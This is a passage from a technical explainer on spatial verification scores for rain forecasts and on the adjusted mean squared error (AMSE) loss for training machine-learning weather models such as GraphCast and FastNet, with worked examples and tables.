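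The number of block sizes limits how far the algorithm can move a feature. If a forecast storm is farther than that from the real one, the algorithm can't match them, and the arrows shrink the forecast storm instead of moving it. Arrows within one storm can also point in different directions, which may reflect an error in the storm's shape or an artefact of the matching more than an error in its location.

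Han and Szunyogh changed the algorithm to deal with both problems. They average the arrows, move all the forecast rain by that average, and repeat until the match stops improving. In one test, they shifted an eight-pixel-wide square of rain by 12 pixels in each direction. Only a quarter of it lay within the search distance, but matching that quarter moved the whole square closer, and a second round completed the match. The drawback is that the method treats all the rain in the area as one weather system.

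In one study, forecasts of 32 named US winter storms had an average location error of about 110 km one day ahead, 250 km after three days and 750 km after a week, levelling off at about two weeks. The error was already about 40 km at the start of the forecast. Forecasts of features a few hundred kilometres across would therefore often incur the full double penalty within days.

### Comparing rain areas

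Forecasters tend to talk about rain areas rather than pixels, and object scores try to do the same. The structure-amplitude-location score (SAL), which Wernli and colleagues introduced in 2008, consists of three numbers that are all zero for a perfect forecast:

- S (structure) compares how broad and flat the rain areas are, using each area's total rain divided by its peak.
- A (amplitude) is the forecast's average rain minus the observed average, divided by the mean of the two.
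- L (location) combines the distance between the two maps' centres of mass with a comparison of how widely the rain areas are scattered.

In the ten-cell example, the near miss has S = 0, A = 0 and L = 0.11, because it is one cell off and the ends of the row are nine cells apart. The storm five cells off has L = 0.56. The blurred forecast has the right amount of rain and an L of only 0.06, but its S is 0.67 because its rain is too broad and flat. SAL is therefore useful for evaluating models trained on MSE, since it measures blurring and displacement separately. For a dry forecast, A is −2, the lowest possible value, but S and L have no meaning because there is no rain to locate.

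Unlike SAL, the Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE) pairs individual rain areas. It smooths the maps, applies a threshold and treats each connected patch as an object. As Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues explain in *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, MODE then matches forecast and observed objects that are similar in location, area, intensity, curvature and orientation. A user learns that a particular rain area was forecast, for instance, 80 km too far east and a third too large, which no single error figure can convey.

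The result of matching objects depends on the smoothing, the threshold and the matching rules, and objects too far apart don't match at all. How the matches are summarized can also change the result. Davis and colleagues used MODE to compare two American models with 4 km grids on 32 forecasts. One model was better when they took the median match quality over all forecast objects, but the two were nearly equal when they took it over all observed objects. The weaker model had produced a few forecasts with many false alarms, which are objects that appear only in the forecast and so count only in the first median.

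### Moving the rain

Transport distances measure how far forecast rain would have to move to match the rain that fell, and they don't require defining objects. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the rain moves under the plan that requires the least transport.

In the ten-cell example, the distance is 1 cell for the near miss and 5 for the forecast that puts the storm five cells away. The blurred forecast has a distance of 0.5, because half of its water is already in place. The uniform drizzle, which had a lower MSE than the near miss, has a distance of 3.1. A dry forecast has no water to move, so it must be scored separately.

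The transport distance can also remove or reverse the reward for blurring a forecast when the storm's location is uncertain. If the storm is equally likely to hit cell 3 or cell 4, choosing one cell and splitting the rain between them both have an expected distance of 0.5. If cells 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, putting the whole storm in cell 4 gives an expected distance of 0.67, against 0.89 for spreading the rain evenly over all three. MSE would favour the even spread.

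Finding the exact plan is too slow for global maps, since the computing time grows with the cube of the number of grid points. Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2023), in *Estimating location errors in precipitation forecasts with the Wasserstein and Attribution distances*, tried two fast approximations on ECMWF forecasts. Skok and Lledó (2024), in *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts*, adapted one of them, the precipitation attribution distance (PAD), to the globe. Their program first cancels rain that is in the same cell in both maps. It picks a random rainy cell in one map, finds the nearest rainy cell in the other, pairs as much water as both cells contain, and removes that water from both. It then does the same starting from the other map, and keeps alternating. PAD is the average distance between the pairs, weighted by the amount of water. The random choices hardly affect the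 result when there are more than about 1,000 rainy points.

Late in this process, the program can pair rain from a European cyclone with leftover rain in the tropics. Skok and Lledó therefore leave rain unpaired if the nearest match is more than 3,000 km away. For one nine-day forecast, this cutoff reduced the PAD from 786 to 585 km, even though the program still paired about 95% of the rain. The absolute value of the PAD thus depends heavily on the cutoff, which they call a partly subjective choice. Cutoffs of 2,000 and 4,000 km did not change the ranking of regions or lead times.

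When PAD was applied to seven years of HRES rain forecasts, from June 2016 to May 2023, the average location error in the mid-latitudes grew from about 130 km one day ahead to 675 km nine days ahead. In the tropics, the error started higher, at about 230 km, because individual storms there are hard to place. It reached only 495 km because the main rain belt stays in roughly the same position. The overlap between forecast and observed rain fell from about 50% to 25%.

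Global location errors measured by PAD fell significantly over the seven years for forecasts three and five days ahead, while RMSE showed almost no significant improvements and got worse in many regions. This would be expected if the double penalty hides better placement. The comparison is limited, though, because Skok and Lledó used HRES's own forecasts for the first few hours as the truth. Biases shared by the short-range and longer-range forecasts therefore cancelled out, and upgrades to the model changed the truth as well as the forecasts.

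Smoothing generally increased PAD for forecasts a few days ahead, as it should, but had mixed effects at longer lead times. Forecasters can also reduce PAD by adding rain everywhere or multiplying the amounts, though this leaves more rain unpaired. Skok and Lledó advise users to always check the unpaired amount alongside PAD.

A transport plan can also show how much of an ordinary error score comes from misplacement. When the totals match, every millimetre of rain that the plan moves adds 2 mm to the total absolute error, 1 mm where rain is missing and 1 mm where there is too much. Sorting the moved rain by distance shows how much of the MAE comes from, for example, displacements of less than 100 km. Lledó, Skok and Haiden announced this use in 2024 in *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, along with a split of MSE into three non-negative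 terms, one of them linked to the double penalty. They planned to use that term to screen forecasts, but the announcement contains neither the formula nor any results.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) uses a better-known split of MSE into three terms, which measure the uncertainty of the weather, the information in the forecast, and miscalibration. Miscalibration is zero only if the forecast equals the average outcome over the occasions when the model makes that forecast. Suppose a model always puts 10 mm in cell 3, while the storm hits cells 3 and 4 equally often. Computed cell by cell, miscalibration accounts for 5 of its expected MSE of 10, and correcting it produces the blurred forecast. This split therefore counts the penalty for sharpness as a fault in the forecast, whereas a measure of the double penalty would let a verifier exclude it.

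### Five ellipses and 27 real forecasts

To see how the families differ, Ahijevych and colleagues asked the developers of many methods to apply them to the same artificial forecasts. The observed rain is a tall, narrow ellipse with a heavier core, on a grid with points about 4 km apart. All five forecasts put the ellipse too far to the right, and three also get its shape or size wrong.

The table shows two traditional scores and results from three families. The last column comes from *Spatial verification using a true metric* (Zhu, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2011). Its score averages a measure of overlap with the mean distance from each observed rainy pixel to the nearest forecast rainy pixel. Han and Szunyogh compiled the MODE and DAS ranks, where 1 is the best.

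| Forecast error | RMSE (mm) | Threat score | FSS shows skill from | MODE rank | DAS rank | Distance of Zhu and colleagues (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points off | 3.5 | 0 | 200 km | 1 | 1 | 46 |
| 200 points off | 3.5 | 0 | no reasonable scale | 5 | 2 | 120 |
| 125 points off, four times too large | 5.6 | 0 | no scale tested | 3 | 5 | 98 |
| 125 points off, right area but too wide and short | 3.5 | 0 | 550 km | 4 | 4 | 84 |
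| 125 points off, eight times too large | 6.9 | 0.11 | no scale tested | 2 | 3 | 112 |

RMSE is the same for displacements of 50 and 200 points. The threat score is highest for the forecast with eight times too much rain, because only that forecast overlaps the truth. All the spatial scores rank the 50-point displacement first, but their other rankings differ. MODE ranks the hugely oversized forecast second and the perfectly shaped forecast displaced by 200 points last. DAS ranks the 200-point displacement second, but only because it lies beyond the search distance, so the score does not measure the displacement and counts the storm as a false alarm.

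Ahijevych and colleagues found that object and deformation methods were best at measuring displacement. Neighbourhood scores respond to displacement but can't separate it from other errors. Only the deformation methods clearly identified the error in an ellipse that was too wide and short, which appeared as a rotation in MODE. When a storm is only displaced, the exact transport distance equals the displacement. PAD comes very close, giving 50.1 points for a 50-point shift of a circular storm.

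The project also tested the scores against human judgement by having a panel of 26 scientists rate 27 real forecasts of hourly rain, from three models on nine days. One model's forecasts for 1 June and 4 June 2005 had equally poor equitable threat scores, but the panel clearly preferred the 1 June forecast, which had captured a long curved band of storms. Most of the spatial methods agreed with the panel. By the FSS, the 1 June forecast was useful for light rain down to 60 km, while the 4 June forecast was not useful at any scale. DAS ranked the two forecasts in the panel's order at a threshold of 1 mm and in the opposite order at 1.5 mm.

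Across all 27 forecasts, the case for spatial scores is weaker. Han and Szunyogh found that the panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with DAS, 0.41 with the equitable threat score and 0.53 with a simple measure of whether the total amount of rain was right. For the location parts of DAS, SAL and their own method, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.23. With so few forecasts, a correlation below about 0.38 could easily be chance, so these figures can't establish which score is best. The panel also included statisticians and software engineers, and nobody had told its members what the forecasts were for. Still, the results give little evidence that location scores match people's overall impression of a forecast. These scores are better for answering specific questions, such as how far the forecast misplaced the rain.

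### Obstacles to using these scores in training

Most spatial scores that give credit for near misses can't be used directly as a loss function to train a model. Training requires the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if each output changed slightly.

Thresholds remove most of this information. If a cell has 0.4 mm of forecast rain and the threshold is 1 mm, raising the forecast to 0.5 mm has no effect on the FSS. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the score jumps when a cell crosses the threshold. Comparing the average rain in each window would restore a gradient, but the score would still be based on squared error, so smoothing the forecast could still improve it. Moving a forecast storm one cell closer to the observed storm would also leave the score unchanged if the two were still too far apart to share a window.

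Matching causes another kind of jump. In MODE, a little extra rain between two patches can merge them into one object and change every pairing. DAS chooses among nine whole-block shifts at each step, and PAD pairs cells at random. PAD takes one to two minutes on a single processor core to compare two global rain maps at 9 km. That is fast for verification but very slow for a training run that has to compare many variables over thousands of steps.

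A score's flaws also matter more when it is used as a loss, because training pushes a model towards whatever the score rewards. The FSS can reward too much rain, which a verifier may never notice, but training on it would push a network to forecast too much rain. Statisticians prefer proper scores, which on average give the best result to forecasters who report what they believe. Spatial scores mostly developed separately from that work. According to the European Meteorological Society's *Verification for AI- and physics-based weather prediction* (2026), a World Meteorological Organization project called Bridging The Gap is now trying to connect the two, and held its first workshop in Reading in June 2026.

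Antonio suggests looking at scores that keep the different errors in separate terms. One is the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which hydrologists use to evaluate models of river flow. It is 1 minus the square root of

(r − 1)² + (ratio of means − 1)² + (ratio of standard deviations − 1)²

The score requires no threshold or matching and has a usable gradient almost everywhere. Misplacing a storm still lowers the score by reducing r, but for a given r, weakening the forecast storm now lowers it further.

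## Splitting squared error into amplitude and phase, scale by scale

The Kling–Gupta efficiency has separate terms for errors of correlation and variation, and squared error can be split in a similar way. The split shows where the reward for blurring comes from. Subich and colleagues designed the adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) to remove that reward by changing a single factor in one of the terms.

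### The older split

Let S be the standard deviation of the forecast over all grid cells, T that of the truth, and r the correlation between them. Then

MSE = (difference in means)² + (S − T)² + 2ST(1 − r)

The first term is the squared bias, the second measures whether the forecast varies as much as the truth, and the third measures whether it varies in the right places. Takacs used this split in 1985 to compare numerical schemes for carrying a substance along with the wind. He called the sum of the first two terms the dissipation error and the third the dispersion error. Agronomists use the same three terms to check crop models, and *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* recommends them over the usual regression of one set of values on the other. Murphy's *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error and Their Relationships to the Correlation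 Coefficient* (1988) arranges the same quantities as a skill score relative to climatology. With no bias and T = 1, this is the formula (s − r)² + 1 − r², which explains why training on MSE blurs a forecast.

Applied to the ten-cell example, with 10 mm of rain in cell 3, the split gives:

| Forecast | Bias term | Variation term | Correlation term | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm one cell off | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
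| No storm | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 mm in every cell | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 mm in the true cell and 5 mm next to it | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The dry forecast and the drizzle give no information about where the storm is, yet their correlation term is zero because (1 − r) is multiplied by S, which is zero for any forecast without variation. The variation term penalizes the missing storm by 9 mm², but this is less than the near miss's correlation term of 20 mm².

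### From grid cells to wavenumbers

This split treats the whole map as one set of numbers. Finding the scales at which a forecast is too weak requires making the same split separately for each scale.

The wave patterns that make up a field on the globe are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Besides its total wavenumber k, each pattern has a zonal wavenumber l, whose magnitude is the number of waves around a circle of latitude. Since l runs from −k to k, there are 2k + 1 patterns for each k. The single pattern at k = 0 is the global average. The three at k = 1 describe contrasts between opposite halves of the globe, such as a warm northern hemisphere and a cold southern one. At k = 100 there are 201 patterns.

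A forecast then consists of one coefficient a(k,l) for each pattern, and the truth of one coefficient b(k,l). The coefficients are complex numbers. The size of each gives the amplitude of the wave and its angle gives the position of the crests. Parseval's theorem states that the average of a field's square over the globe, weighted by area, equals the sum of the squared sizes of its coefficients. Applied to the difference between forecast and truth, it gives

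MSE = the sum over all k and l of |a(k,l) − b(k,l)|²

So it makes no difference whether one adds up squared errors over grid cells or over wave patterns. But the patterns come sorted by scale, and grouping those with the same k yields two useful quantities. The power spectral density (PSD) is the variance that a field holds at wavenumber k:

PSD(f) = the sum over l of |a(k,l)|²

and likewise PSD(y) for the truth. The coherence is the correlation between forecast and truth at that wavenumber:

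Coh = [the sum over l of the real part of a(k,l) × b(k,l)*] / √(PSD(f) × PSD(y))

The asterisk reverses the sign of the coefficient's angle. Each product is then positive when the two waves line up, zero when they are a quarter of a wavelength apart, and negative when the crests of one fall on the troughs of the other. Coherence therefore ranges from −1 to 1, unlike the quantity of the same name in signal processing, which is never negative.

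Expanding the square gives the spectral form of MSE:

MSE = the sum over k of [PSD(f) + PSD(y) − 2√(PSD(f) × PSD(y)) × Coh]

This is the single-variable formula applied at each wavenumber. For a given coherence, MSE is lowest when the amplitude ratio, √(PSD(f)/PSD(y)), equals the coherence. *Learning to Advect* (2026), which introduces a weather model called PARADIS, plots the amplitude ratio and coherence side by side as a diagnostic. PARADIS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all come close to this optimum, while the amplitude ratio of ECMWF's physics-based HRES is about 1 at every wavenumber.

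Joining the ends of the ten-cell row to make a ring gives a small version of the calculation, with wavenumbers from 0 to 5:

| Wavenumber | Wavelength (cells) | True power | Near miss: coherence | Near miss: MSE | Blurred: amplitude ratio | Blurred: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.31 | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
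| 3 | 3.3 | 2 | −0.31 | 5.24 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.81 | 7.24 | 0.31 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 10 | | 20 | | 5 |

The near miss has the right power at every wavenumber, and more than 80% of its error comes from wavenumbers 3 to 5. The blurred forecast, with 5 mm in each of two cells, keeps nearly all of the longest wave's amplitude and none of the shortest's. At wavenumbers 1 to 4, its coherence equals its amplitude ratio, as it should for the average of two equally likely outcomes.

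### The term that rewards blurring

Rearranging the spectral form gives the older split at each wavenumber, without the bias, which now sits at k = 0:

MSE = the sum over k of [(√PSD(f) − √PSD(y))² + 2√(PSD(f) × PSD(y)) × (1 − Coh)]

The first term is the amplitude error. The second is the error from poor coherence, and it has the same fault as before because its size depends on the forecast's own power. A model that cannot raise its coherence at some scale can still shrink the second term by weakening its features there. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models that emulate exoplanet climates, identifies the forecast's power as the factor that rewards blurring.

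Subich and colleagues replace the square root with the larger of the two powers:

AMSE = the sum over k of [(√PSD(f) − √PSD(y))² + 2 max(PSD(f), PSD(y)) × (1 − Coh)]

If the forecast is weaker than the truth, the factor is now the true power, and weakening the forecast further saves nothing. Take one wavenumber with a true power of 1 and a coherence of 0.6:

| Amplitude ratio | Amplitude term | Coherence term in MSE | Coherence term in AMSE | MSE | AMSE |
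|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

MSE is lowest at a ratio of 0.6, where the forecast has lost 64% of its variance. AMSE is lowest at 1, but it rises by only 0.04 when features are 20% too weak and by 0.39 when they are 20% too strong. Training on AMSE therefore still penalizes a model only slightly for mild smoothing, and much more for overshooting.

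This lopsidedness comes from the maximum. Subich and colleagues considered always using the true power instead, which would have made the penalty for overshooting 0.04 as well. They preferred the maximum because it leaves the loss unchanged when forecast and truth are exchanged.

On the ring of ten cells, the two losses compare as follows, counting coherence as zero wherever a forecast has no power:

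| Forecast | MSE | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Storm one cell off | 20 | 20 |
| Storm five cells off | 20 | 20 |
| No storm | 10 | 30 |
| 1 mm in every cell | 9 | 27 |
| 5 mm in the true cell and 5 mm next to it | 5 | 9.7 |

AMSE penalises a near miss no less than MSE does. It still counts a misplaced storm as both a miss and a false alarm, and a storm one cell off still scores no better than one five cells off. Compared with misplacing the storm, leaving it out halves the error under MSE but raises it by half under AMSE. The blurred forecast still beats a near miss, but a modeller who doesn't know which of the two cells the storm will hit gains almost nothing by blurring. Guessing one cell gives an average AMSE of 10, and splitting the rain between the two gives 9.7. Under MSE the figures are 10 and 5. AMSE therefore corrects the double penalty's effect on training but keeps the penalty itself,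 so verification still needs neighbourhood and transport scores.

### Properties of the adjusted loss

AMSE is zero only for a perfect forecast, since a zero value requires the right power and a coherence of 1 at every wavenumber. It has the same units as MSE, is never smaller than MSE, and equals it when the forecast has the right power at every scale. The two are almost identical for forecasts close to the truth, because they differ by a product of the amplitude mismatch and the lack of coherence, which are both small. Training on AMSE is therefore nearly the same as training on MSE at the largest scales, which current models predict well for several days.

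A small step that lowers AMSE moves the power towards its true value if coherence is held fixed, and raises the coherence if power is held fixed. These two aims conflict under MSE but not under AMSE.

The formula adds no parameters to MSE, so nobody has to choose a cutoff scale or a weight for amplitude errors relative to coherence errors. One could add such a weight, but Subich and colleagues found they did not need it.

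The triangle inequality is the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. MSE satisfies it once you take the square root, but AMSE doesn't. Take one wave with an amplitude of 1 and a second with an amplitude of 0.1, whose crests line up with the first wave's troughs. The square root of the AMSE between them is 2.19. Going from the first to the second through a third wave, which has an amplitude of 0.1 and is in step with the first, gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The detour is shorter because shifting a very weak wave adds little to AMSE. This hardly matters for training, which always compares a forecast directly with the truth, but it would matter if AMSE were used as a distance, for instance to sort weather maps into groups.

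The root of AMSE can still serve as a score. *ThousandWorlds* computed it for all the methods in its benchmark to check whether RMSE had unfairly favoured the smoother ones. It was 9% to 14% higher than RMSE across all methods and subsets of the data, so no method had gained much from smoothing. However, the benchmark's fields were very coarse, and blurring has little effect on such fields.

### Why the split has to be made at each scale

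A simpler option is to replace ST with the larger of S² and T² in the older split, without using harmonics. Subich and colleagues warn that a model could then make up for missing fine detail by making the coarse patterns too strong.

Suppose that 90% of a field's variance lies at coarse scales, which the model predicts perfectly, and 10% at fine scales, which it cannot predict at all. A sharp forecast has realistic but misplaced fine detail. A smooth forecast has no fine detail, but its coarse patterns are 5% too strong, which brings its total variance up to the right value. With a true variance of 1, a single adjusted loss for the whole map is 0.20 for the sharp forecast and 0.10 for the smooth one, so the smooth forecast still scores better. If the loss is calculated separately at each scale and summed, it is 0.20 for the sharp forecast and 0.30 for the smooth one.

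Grouping by wavenumber also provides enough pairs of values to calculate a correlation. At a single grid point, a deterministic forecast and the truth have only one pair, which is too few to show whether the forecast varies too little, so a point-by-point calculation would need an ensemble. At wavenumber 100, there are 201 pairs of coefficients from one forecast.

Coarse scales dominate the sum over wavenumbers because atmospheric variance falls off steeply towards fine scales, roughly as k⁻³ down to wavelengths of 500 to 1,000 km and more slowly below that. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute that uses AMSE under the name modified spherical harmonic (MSH) loss. They found that errors beyond about wavenumber 50 had too little influence, so they multiplied the loss at each wavenumber by a weight that grows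 with k.

Dunstan and colleagues also had to rebalance the variables. On their 1° grid, the power of geopotential spans more than six orders of magnitude from the coarsest to the finest scales, while the power of humidity spans only three. Without a correction, the loss gave too much weight to humidity and north–south wind and too little to temperature and geopotential. They therefore divided each variable's loss by its typical AMSE between two real states six hours apart, which adds parameters to the loss for the whole weather model, though the AMSE formula may have none.

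### Coherence and displacement

For a single wave, amplitude and phase errors separate cleanly. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physical equations, compares the factor by which a network multiplies a wave in one step with the exact factor, which shifts the wave without changing its amplitude. In the complex plane, the part of the error along the exact factor damps or amplifies the wave, and the part at right angles to it makes the wave run fast or slow. Classical numerical schemes tend to make one kind of error or the other. The upwind scheme mainly damps waves, while the Crank–Nicolson scheme preserves their amplitude but moves them at the wrong speed.

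AMSE works with all the waves at a given wavenumber together. Their coefficients can be treated as the components of a single vector, whose length is the square root of the power and whose direction represents the weather pattern at that scale. Coherence is the cosine of the angle between the forecast vector and the true one. Moving a storm turns the vector, but so does anything else that changes the pattern, such as a front with the wrong orientation, a storm of the wrong shape, or random noise.

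A pure amplitude error can also lower the coherence. Suppose two waves with the same total wavenumber have equal amplitudes in reality. A forecast puts both in the right position but gives one three times the amplitude of the other. If the total power is right, the amplitude term is zero but the coherence is 0.89, so the entire error appears in the term meant to measure phase.

The reverse also happens. On the ring of ten cells, the storm five cells off has a coherence of 1 at wavenumbers 2 and 4, because five cells is a whole number of wavelengths at both. The coherence at one scale therefore doesn't determine the distance, and "phase error" is only an approximate name for the second term. Garg and colleagues describe the loss as a sum of amplitude errors for individual patterns and a separately weighted phase error, which makes the two kinds of error seem more separate than they are. In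 fact, the amplitude term compares only the total power at each wavenumber, and the other term covers all other errors in the pattern.

### What the loss asks for when the weather is uncertain

Training on MSE pushes forecasts towards the conditional mean. Subich and colleagues show that AMSE favors full amplitude instead, but they do not derive which pattern should have that amplitude. The pattern follows from their formula under a few assumptions.

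Consider one wavenumber, and assume that the true power P is the same in every possible outcome, so that only the direction of the arrow is uncertain. Divide each possible true arrow by its length and average the results. The average arrow has a length c between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the outcomes are similar and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The expected coherence of any forecast is c times the cosine of the angle between the forecast and this average arrow, so the best forecast points along the average, where the expected coherence is c. If the forecast has amplitude A, its expected loss is then

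(A − √P)² + 2 max(A², P) × (1 − c)

When A is below √P, only the first term changes with A, and it falls as A rises. When A is above √P, both terms rise with A. The minimum is therefore at A = √P, which is full amplitude.

Because all outcomes have the same power, the average arrow points in the same direction as the conditional mean, whose amplitude is c√P. So AMSE asks for the conditional mean, re-inflated at each wavenumber to the strength of real weather. This is different from picking one of the possible outcomes at random. A random pick is just as sharp, but its expected coherence is only c², because the forecast and the truth both scatter around the average. With P = 1 and c = 0.6, the expected losses are:

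| Forecast | Amplitude ratio | Coherence | MSE | AMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Re-inflated conditional mean | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random pick from the possible outcomes | 1 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Under AMSE, a randomly drawn outcome scores worse than even the blurred conditional mean. Training on AMSE therefore does not push a model to behave like an ensemble member, although each forecast may look like one.

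Re-inflation can work very well. Suppose that on the ring of ten cells the storm has an 80% chance of hitting cell 4 and a 10% chance each of hitting cells 3 and 5. The forecast that minimizes expected MSE has 8 mm in cell 4 and 1 mm on either side, whereas minimizing expected AMSE gives 10 mm in cell 4 and nothing elsewhere, a full-strength storm in the most likely place. The same holds for any fixed shape whose position follows a bell curve, because such uncertainty weakens each wave without shifting it.

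With two equally likely cells, the best forecast under AMSE has 7.3 mm in one and 5.3 mm in the other, with values elsewhere on the ring ranging from −3 to 2 mm. Its expected AMSE is 7.4, compared with 10 for the sharp guess and 9.7 for the blurred forecast. A realistic forecast needs the right spectrum, but this one has exactly the right power at every wavenumber and still doesn't look like any real rain field.

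Each wavenumber also has only one total variance for the entire globe. Suppose that half of the variance at some scale lies in a region where the model predicts it perfectly, and the other half in a region where it is unpredictable. The conditional mean is right in the first region and flat in the second. Scaling it up to restore the total variance makes features in the first region 41% too strong and leaves the second flat. Real differences in predictability are less extreme, but forecasters who check only global spectra would miss this kind of error.

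Assuming fixed power is reasonable for most variables. As Subich and colleagues point out, a wrong but realistic forecast of weather at 2,000 km scales wouldn't much change the amount of energy at 100 km, only its location. Power still varies somewhat, and because AMSE penalizes overshooting so heavily, the best forecast amplitude is slightly below the average true amplitude. At wavenumber 100, if the 201 coefficients vary independently and the coherence is 0.6, the true amplitude varies by about 5% and the best forecast amplitude is about 7% below the true average. Using the true power in place of the maximum would avoid this shortfall, but the loss would no longer be symmetric.

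The derivation also assumes that the network is flexible enough to reach the optimum and is trained on one forecast step. When a network is trained over a rollout, each forecast must also be a good starting point for the next.

### A version based on maximum likelihood

In an appendix, Subich and colleagues consider a loss with a firmer statistical basis. At fine scales, the coefficients at one wavenumber look much like random draws from a bell curve. One can therefore treat a single forecast as if it described a whole distribution, with a part correlated with the truth and a random part, and ask which forecast makes the observed weather most likely. For a forecast with amplitude ratio s and coherence r, this means minimizing

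½ log[s²(1 − r²)] + (1 − rs)² / [2s²(1 − r²)]

The best amplitude ratio is again below 1, but much closer to 1 than under MSE. Subich and colleagues report that it falls to about 0.66 near a coherence of 0.4, where the best ratio under MSE would be 0.4. However, they print the formula behind that figure without the ½ in front of the logarithm. With the ½ restored, the lowest ratio is 0.87, at a coherence of about 0.58, and the ratio returns to 1 when the coherence is zero. The correction makes sense, since a forecaster who knows nothing about where the features are should still expect them to have their usual strength. With the correction, this loss is also closer to AMSE than it appears in the appendix. At worst, the forecast would lose a quarter of its variance, compared with more than half at a ratio of 0.66.

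They did not use it for training because its optimum is less intuitive than full amplitude and the formula breaks down as coherence approaches 1. Near that limit, the random part has almost no variance, so the logarithm tends to minus infinity and the second term divides by nearly zero. Large-scale patterns in a six-hour forecast have coherence this close to 1.

### Rainfall

AMSE is better suited to fields that vary around an average, such as temperature or wind, than to rain, which is zero over most of the map, intense in a few places and never negative. For waves to add up to an isolated shower, crests of many wavelengths must coincide at the shower, and the waves must cancel everywhere else. The power at each wavenumber measures how strong the waves are but not whether they cancel, so the forecast for two equally likely cells has a correct spectrum but still contains 3 mm of negative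 rain. Total power also depends on how much it rains that day, so the assumption of fixed power is weaker for rain.

Subich and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why precipitation benefited least when they trained GraphCast on AMSE. They note that the coefficients of a rain field don't resemble the normally distributed values for which the split is meaningful.

### Regional grids

Computing spherical harmonics requires data from the entire globe, and fast software for this usually requires a regular latitude-longitude grid. FastNet's grid has fewer points near the poles, so Dunstan and colleagues convert forecast and truth to a regular grid at every training step. They calculate the conversion weights once in advance, so the conversion adds little computation.

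A model that covers only one country has no global field to transform. It can use ordinary Fourier waves on a rectangle, but these extend across the whole domain. When the power at some wavenumber is too low, the amplitude term therefore pushes the model to strengthen its existing pattern at that wavenumber everywhere, including places where the forecast is already strong enough. Subich and colleagues suggested that such grids use wavelets, which are short bursts of waves that have a location as well as a scale.

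*Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches in an experimental version of FastNet with a grid spacing of 1.5 km over the United Kingdom and about 31 km elsewhere. A wavelet transform separates each field by scale and by six orientations. The loss applies the AMSE formula to the wavelet coefficients at each scale and orientation, and plain MSE to the smooth remainder. The loss still sums power over the whole domain, so the method is only partly local.

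To see where each loss would push a model, they blurred a real map of UK temperature and calculated how the loss would respond to a small change at every grid point. MSE's response followed the local error, regardless of scale. The Fourier version of AMSE responded to the missing detail, but across much of the domain, including the sea. The wavelet version's response was concentrated on land, where blurring had removed the most detail, and especially in mountainous areas such as the Scottish Highlands.

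They then trained one model with each loss and ran forecasts throughout 2023. In 24-hour forecasts, the MSE model had too little power at short wavelengths, most clearly in wind and rain. The Fourier model recovered some of that power, and the wavelet model recovered more. Against 114 weather stations, the wavelet model's RMSE was only slightly higher than the MSE model's. It also generally had lower RMSE than the Fourier model, especially for the upper air. For rain, the wavelet model had the highest fractions skill score at most thresholds and window sizes, though it led the Fourier model by less than it led the MSE model.

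The comparison probably favors wavelets somewhat. The wavelet model used its loss from the start of training, for both the globe and the UK. The Fourier model started from the MSE model and used AMSE only in the later stages and only for the UK, keeping MSE for the globe. Some of the difference may therefore come from how long and where each loss was used. But the test with the blurred map involves no training, and it independently supports the argument about location.

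The model trained with the Fourier loss forecast heavy rain more often than the one trained with MSE, and the wavelet loss improved this further, but all three models still underestimated the most intense rainfall, even in short forecasts. Chappell and colleagues also found that the wavelet model did not fully reproduce the long streaks that moving showers leave in six-hour rain totals. A loss that compares one map at a time does not measure how showers move between maps.

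## Fine-tuning GraphCast and FastNet with the adjusted loss

The main tests of AMSE on global models started with models already trained with MSE. Subich and colleagues at Canada's weather service fine-tuned a published 0.25° version of GraphCast. Dunstan and colleagues then did the same with the 1° version of FastNet. Both experiments restored much of the missing fine detail, but some of the detail in the resulting forecasts is physically unrealistic.

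### Retraining GraphCast

Training a model of GraphCast's size from scratch takes one GPU about a year. Subich and colleagues expected fine-tuning to take much less time, because when they trained a coarse GraphCast on MSE, its amplitude ratio had quickly settled near its coherence. A short period of training with a different loss might therefore be enough to bring the ratio back to 1.

Subich and colleagues started from a GraphCast checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained model, that Google DeepMind had released for operational use. For each six-hour step, the model predicts six variables at 13 heights and five more at the surface, about 86 million numbers. DeepMind had trained it on ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and then on the analyses that HRES used as starting data from 2016 to 2021. Subich and colleagues continued training it on the HRES analyses for the same years. They replaced the MSE of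 each variable at each height with its AMSE and kept GraphCast's weights for adding up the errors.

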